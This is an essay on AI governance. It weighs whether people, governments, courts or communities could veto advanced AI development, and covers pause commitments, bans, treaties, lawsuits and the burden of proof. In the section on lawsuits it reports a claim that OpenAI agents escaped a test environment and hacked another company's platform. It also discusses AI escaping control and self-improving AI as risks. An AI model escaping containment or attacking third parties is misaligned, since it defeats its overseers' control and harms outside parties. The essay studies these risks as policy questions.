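Ruth was at risk from heart disease before anyone built advanced AI, whereas the company would be adding a new danger. This difference seems to matter, but only up to a point. Suppose an asteroid has a 50% chance of killing everyone. A rocket would certainly deflect it, but the rocket itself has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Nobody is to blame for the asteroid, and the rocket's builders would be responsible for the new risk, but it would still be absurd to let one person veto the launch.

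The rocket greatly improves everyone's chance of survival, including the person who refuses. If advanced AI did the same, the case for a veto would be much weaker. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help countries avoid war. But he also warns that AI just short of that level might spread the ability to make bioweapons. In that case, AI would have created some of the dangers that better AI might remove.

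In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) borrows a distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in the world, and it accumulates for as long as people use the model. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable model. A pause prevents step hazard, but state hazard keeps accumulating. That is a real drawback of pausing, but AI companies can't treat state hazard as an external threat when they argue for building something more powerful, because their own models created it.

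### Can a delay be undone?

People can end a delay but can't undo extinction, which gives humanity as a whole a reason to wait. For Ruth, the two may be equally permanent, because if she dies during the delay, lifting the ban won't bring her back. The permanence of extinction therefore gives her a reason to wait only if she cares about what happens after her death.

Delays can also be hard to end. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium might turn into a permanent ban. If each new group in charge is healthy and has decades left to live, it may prefer to wait a little longer. And if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities, which would be more dangerous than steady progress. These are good reasons to set an end date and monitor the hardware, but even a badly designed delay leaves people alive to try to fix it.

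The weight Ruth's complaint deserves depends on the size of the risk. A 10% risk of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, as many as now occur from all causes in about thirteen years. A one-in-a-million risk means 8,000, as many as occur in about 70 minutes. This comparison is generous to AI, which couldn't prevent every death immediately because, as Bostrom notes, new treatments need trials and then years to reach most of the world. Even so, letting Daniel delay a cure for years over a one-in-a-million risk would be very hard to justify to Ruth, but at 10% his refusal seems much more reasonable than her demand.

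### Losing the authority to refuse

Even if Ruth can't veto Daniel's refusal, he might lose the authority to refuse for some other reason. Medicine makes an exception for refusals that endanger others, such as when an infectious patient refuses isolation. Critics insist that nobody should deploy solar geoengineering without the consent of states and their citizens. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue for a different exception, under which others can override a refusal if the people refusing are primary contributors to the emissions that cause the climate crisis.

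This exception is attractive because it would be odd for a country to heat the planet and then forbid everybody else to cool it. But it is hard to justify for citizens who spent years opposing their country's emissions, or for children who emitted almost nothing. It also leaves other refusals in place. Northeastern University's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports that the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected that any research on solar geoengineering was highly risky. Scientists replied that not doing the research could be even riskier, which is essentially Ruth's argument. Since the Saami can have contributed only a tiny share of the world's emissions, under this exception they would keep their authority to refuse, however much harm their refusal caused.

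The same is true of most people who refuse advanced AI. Daniel didn't cause his grandmother's heart disease, so he hasn't lost his say in this way. The exception fits AI companies better, because a company that has helped create a dangerous race has a weak claim to refuse restrictions meant to slow that race.

### If one company stops

Companies often answer that stopping alone would only help a less careful rival. In its first safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise in February 2026. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According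 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down without help from regulators.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic for abandoning a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. But a promise to stop when the danger is too great is worth little to people like Daniel if competition is enough reason to drop it.

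Anthropic has also said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics called the statement naive about China and complained that the industry was asking the government to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

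Whether a company protects people by going ahead with advanced AI depends on what its rival would do. Suppose a careful company's project has a 5% chance of killing everyone, a careless rival's has a 10% chance, and the rival will give up if the careful company succeeds first.

- If the rival is 80% likely to build its system once the careful company stops, stopping raises the total risk from 5% to 8%.
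- If the rival is only 30% likely to do so, stopping reduces the risk to 3%.
- If the rival is 80% likely to build its system *whatever* the careful company does, going ahead makes the total nearly 13%, against 8% if the careful company stops.

The argument therefore works only if the careful company's success would keep the rival from taking the risk. Someone must also identify the careful company, and every company in the race can claim to be the careful one.

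A company with a lead can also slow down without losing it. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up, though he thinks current leads are only a few months. Gan's scenario assumes a longer lead, based on an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. In this scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control.

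Gan considers a lab that first spends up to a year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so work that would have needed half of its computing power needs only an eighth, and much of the rest can go to further safety research. If that research is just productive enough to meet Gan's limits on risk and delay, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, which is still eight times the risk in the taxi, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures come from the forecasters' judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Still, a company that points to its rivals should have to explain why it isn't using whatever lead it has.

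Suppose a careful company would make everyone safer by going ahead. If Daniel alone could stop it and did, he would put Ruth in more danger as well as himself, much like the infectious patient who refuses isolation. That is a good reason not to give him a veto over just one company. But he can still object to the rival's project, and to any risk that the careful company could avoid without losing its lead. The competition argument gives a company no reason to oppose rules that would stop its rivals too. A company that says it would stop if the others did should be trying hard to get them to stop.

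## Who could hold a veto over advanced AI, and on what grounds?

Giving all eight billion people a veto over advanced AI would amount to a ban that nobody could lift. Even if researchers made the technology as safe as a toaster, one person's refusal would keep the ban in place.

At least four arrangements weaker than an individual veto could still partly serve its purpose, which is to stop a company from imposing a serious risk on people just because it expects large benefits. They differ in who can refuse and whether refusing requires a good reason.

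| | Who can refuse | What triggers the power | Acceptable grounds | Who reviews a refusal | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ban | Nobody has to, because the answer is no by default | A system that counts as superintelligence | Doubts about safety or lack of public support | A legislature or agency | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Treaty | Governments with a vote | A training run above a set size | Any | Usually nobody | Agreement among those governments |
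| Court order | Anyone the law allows to sue | A lawsuit | A breach of existing law | A judge, then higher courts | A new ruling or a settlement |
| Group veto | Representatives of a community | A threat to a vital interest | Reasons that other groups can accept | A court or commission | A compromise, or a ruling against the veto |

### A ban with conditions

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be built safely and kept under control, and strong public support for building it. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon as a signatory, so support crosses political lines. In its press release, the institute complained that companies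 were going ahead without "broad public consent".

Under such a ban, Daniel wouldn't have to object, because the company would need permission before it started, much as a surgeon needs a patient's agreement and can't take silence as consent. But Daniel wouldn't have a veto. If 80% of the world's people wanted to lift the ban, that would probably count as strong buy-in, and the other 1.6 billion would bear a risk they had refused.

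The scientific condition is also vague. If it means that 95% of experts must agree, slightly more than 5% can keep the ban in place. Many of the relevant experts also work for companies that would profit from lifting it. More seriously, nobody may be able to tell whether superintelligence is safe without building something close to it. Supporters can answer that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems, which the statement doesn't prohibit. If that research never produced enough evidence, the ban would be permanent. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept a permanent ban, but Ruth might not.

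Some legislators want to go further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a federal agency to enforce a ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built despite it. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes the ban as permanent, whereas the statement lets scientists and the public end its ban. The statement covers systems that greatly outperform all humans at nearly every cognitive task, but the bill also covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which arguably includes some systems already on sale.

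Even if this bill or the similar one in Britain became law, companies in other countries would be free to continue.

### Vetoes for governments

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a worldwide ban could work. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the upper limit to train its R1 model, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that companies have already completed. Nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of advanced chips outside monitored facilities.

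A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The proposal keeps the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. If raising the limits required unanimous agreement, each member would have a veto, and adding members would make agreement much harder to reach. If each state independently had a 10% chance of refusing, two states would both agree 81% of the time, but all ten states in a larger council would agree only 35% of the time.

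It would be safer to require every member's agreement to raise the limit on computing, but let any member lower it. As algorithms improve, companies can build more capable systems with the same amount of computing. If they got three times as much out of it every year, then after four years a training run at the limit would achieve what would have taken 81 times as much computing at the start. The council would have to lower the limit just to keep the danger constant, and a state that vetoed the reduction would let the risk grow. A country that had fallen behind might lower the limit to hold back the others, but it would be restricting itself too.

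Governments can also be holdouts. The proposal would offer reluctant countries benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions if those failed. A country willing to join could therefore refuse at first in the hope of a better offer.

Even a government with a veto might not use it to protect its citizens. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears falling behind China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Kenyans would have even less protection because Kenya would have no seat on the council at first.

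### Asking a judge

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or releasing more capable AI systems, and from letting AI direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The court had not ruled by mid-November.

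An injunction is a court order to stop an activity. The neighbours of the cement plant near Albany had to accept payment instead, but payment is useless if everyone is dead, so the case for an injunction against advanced AI is stronger. The right to ask for an injunction is still much weaker than a veto, because the judge can refuse.

The nonprofits need legal grounds beyond their refusal to accept the risk. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to the public's health and safety. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including letting AI systems improve themselves and releasing systems that can escape their developers' control. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports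 that the nonprofits also say they had to divert resources from other work. This claim matters because American courts often want plaintiffs to show an injury of their own, and a danger that everyone shares fits that requirement poorly.

Courts are also reluctant to stop an activity because of a harm that may never happen, so recent incidents are an important part of the case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later. But a judge convinced by this incident alone could order companies to keep their test systems off the internet. To justify stopping all further development, the judge would also have to accept the predictions of catastrophe.

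Other plaintiffs have asked for less. In September, Florida asked a court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. Claims Journal reports that, after Florida's request, an OpenAI spokesperson said policies should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI had a point, since an injunction against one company could help its rivals.

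If enough people sue, the veto problem could return. Suppose fifty groups bring separate cases before different judges, and each case has an independent 5% chance of stopping the whole industry. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. Higher courts would probably overturn some of these orders, but the industry might have to wait months. People who want faster progress can sue too. In September, chatbot subscribers accused four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

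Plaintiffs can also settle. The four nonprofits might drop their case in return for safety promises that Daniel considers worthless, although he is in as much danger as they are.

### Vetoes that need a justification

If 30 members of the Northern Ireland Assembly sign a "petition of concern" against a proposal, it can pass only with enough support from both unionists and nationalists. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* counts 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. Some were about flags or the Irish language, which matter a great deal to one community or the other, but 19 were about welfare reform and five about same-sex marriage.

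Belgium has a milder veto. If a bill threatens the vital interests of the French or Dutch speakers in parliament, they can suspend it for 30 days while the government, which has equal numbers from both groups, looks for a solution. They rarely do this, perhaps because the government will almost certainly have to resign if it can't find one.

*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes a two-part test for a community's veto. A vital interest of the community must be at stake, and the community must justify its veto with reasons that are fair to everyone affected. The community can judge how important the interest is, but an independent body decides whether the reasons are good enough. The paper suggests that this body could use human rights law, which already applies to everyone and which no community can rewrite to suit itself.

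A patient can refuse surgery without giving reasons, so the test, which requires reasons, takes away part of what makes a veto valuable. This matters less for catastrophic AI risk, because a good reason to refuse is easy to state.

### Would a refusal of AI risk pass the test?

People of every religion and political party want to stay alive, and human rights law protects life. A refusal based on the risk of extinction therefore easily passes the first part of the test and partly satisfies the second. A group that opposed AI because its religion forbids thinking machines would fail the second part, since people outside the religion have no reason to agree. A group of illustrators who feared for their jobs would have to explain why those jobs should outweigh everyone else's gains.

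Deciding which evidence to allow is a harder problem. The paper follows the philosopher John Rawls, who allowed people to appeal to science in public debate if it was well established or not especially controversial. No estimate of the risk from AI meets that standard, so a developer could dismiss the objectors' estimate of 10% as private opinion. But the developer's own estimate of one in a million is just as controversial, and the developer needs it to show that the project is fair to the people it endangers.

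Another difficulty is timing. In the paper's example, a legislature wants to let local councils allocate social housing, and a minority that councils have discriminated against tries to veto the change. The paper concludes that the veto would fail, because the change doesn't itself violate anyone's right to housing. Councils might discriminate later, but nobody can know that in advance.

That may be acceptable for housing, since a family that suffers discrimination can complain and perhaps still get a home. Nobody can complain after an extinction, so for irreversible harms the test would have to count a serious chance of a violation as grounds for a veto.

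The objectors would also have to be fair to Ruth, who may die if the technology comes late. Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, deadlock and deliberative umpiring*, suggest judging vetoes with the proportionality tests that courts use in disputes about rights. Courts using these tests consider, roughly, whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder one would be enough, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone, but keeping it off the internet would reduce this to one in a million. Daniel's representatives could insist on keeping it offline. If they vetoed the whole project instead, they would probably fail, because the milder measure would have given them nearly all the protection they wanted.

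It is less clear who Daniel's representatives should be. Ethnic communities are the wrong groups for a danger that everyone shares. The representatives could instead speak for countries without AI companies, or for young people, who stand to lose the most years of life. But if only some groups have vetoes, their members count for more than everyone else, as Levy and O'Flynn point out. Requiring a large majority would treat people more equally, though a large enough minority could still block every decision.

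### Who decides that a project is dangerous?

All four arrangements need a trigger so that the veto doesn't cover harmless software such as spellcheckers. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Abilities are a better guide, but companies and regulators could argue for years about whether a system matches humans across a "broad range" of tasks. The probability of catastrophe matters most, but experts disagree about it more than about the other two.

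*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should not wait for another "warning shot" to settle the question. A small accident might persuade people who ignore predictions, but the first serious accident may not be small.

Regulators could also use the companies' own risk estimates. The nonprofits' complaint cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". A company can hardly object if others take its warnings seriously. But if such statements could trigger a veto, executives would have a good reason to stop making them.

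### Who has to prove it?

When experts disagree about a risk, the burden of proof can decide whether a project goes ahead. Suppose the law allows only projects with less than a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and experts' estimates for one project range from 0.01% to 10%. On the same evidence, the project stops if the developer has to prove that the risk is below the limit, but goes ahead if the objectors have to prove that it is above.

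Either rule will lead to mistakes. Imagine 100 projects, of which 90 are harmless and ten each have a 10% chance of killing everyone.

| Who has to prove their case | Harmless projects stopped | Dangerous projects allowed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 45 | 1 | 10% |
| The objectors | 5 | 6 | 47% |

With these invented numbers, putting the burden on developers stops 40 more harmless projects, some of which might have saved many lives. It also reduces the chance of extinction by 37 percentage points, which seems well worth it. If each dangerous project had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the rule would reduce the chance of extinction by only about five in a million, and the lost projects would matter much more.

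Developers know more about their systems than anyone else, and they can pay for research that would reveal the risk. If objectors have to prove that a system is risky, a developer who never looks for problems makes that harder. But developers can't prove that a system is perfectly safe, and people could demand that proof to ban anything they disliked.

I think the best solution is to divide the burden of proof. Objectors would first have to offer credible evidence of a serious danger, such as a model that escaped a test environment or a risk estimate from experts who could explain their reasoning. A frightening story wouldn't be enough to stop a project. The developer would then have to show that the risk was below a limit announced in advance, and couldn't go ahead just because the risk was uncertain.

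### Are governments already obliged to act?

If international law already requires governments to protect people from AI, a government that does nothing may bear the burden of justifying its inaction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the law does require this. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse delaying measures against serious and irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law, though they admit that lawyers still debate its exact content. Human rights law also requires governments to protect life. They argue that together these rules oblige governments to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

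The precautionary principle supports the change that the justificatory test needs, since it lets people object before an irreversible harm is certain. But an obligation to reduce a risk is much weaker than a veto. A government might meet it with safety tests or licences, and Daniel could still face a risk he had refused. A Kenyan would also have trouble finding a court that could enforce the obligation against the United States.

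The precautionary principle does not always favour stopping, since a delay might also lead to irreversible harm. The principle is most useful against a government that treats expert disagreement as a reason to do nothing, and it helps less in choosing between two serious dangers.

Druzin and colleagues also mention an actual veto, in which one person blocked safety rules for AI rather than AI development. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill intended to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and the companies continued as before.

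### Deadlock, capture and abuse

Northern Ireland's government collapsed several times because one of the main parties walked out, leaving civil servants to run much of the country for years. A deadlock over a new AI model would usually do less damage, since people could keep using the existing ones, but it would seriously harm patients waiting for a cure. A time limit is therefore a good idea. A refusal could expire after a year unless the people behind it showed that the danger remained. Belgium's 30-day limit would be too short for a serious safety investigation.

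A company could also pay a group to veto a rival's project, much as foreign powers paid members of the Polish parliament to use their vetoes. If each veto applied to every similar project, including the company's own, the company would lose most of the benefit. It could also try to influence whoever reviews the vetoes. In Bosnia, a constitutional court reviews some vetoes, and Bosnian Serb parties have contested its decisions and obstructed the appointment of new judges. Companies might put less pressure on a commission that only gave advice, but they could also ignore it more easily.

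A group might also refuse a safe project to win an unrelated concession. Having to give reasons makes this harder. In 2020, Northern Ireland's parties agreed to use petitions of concern only as a last resort and to explain each one, and for the next two years nobody submitted any. Then the Democratic Unionist Party brought down the government over trade rules by walking out, which required no explanation. An AI treaty would have the same weakness if governments had to justify every refusal but could withdraw at will.
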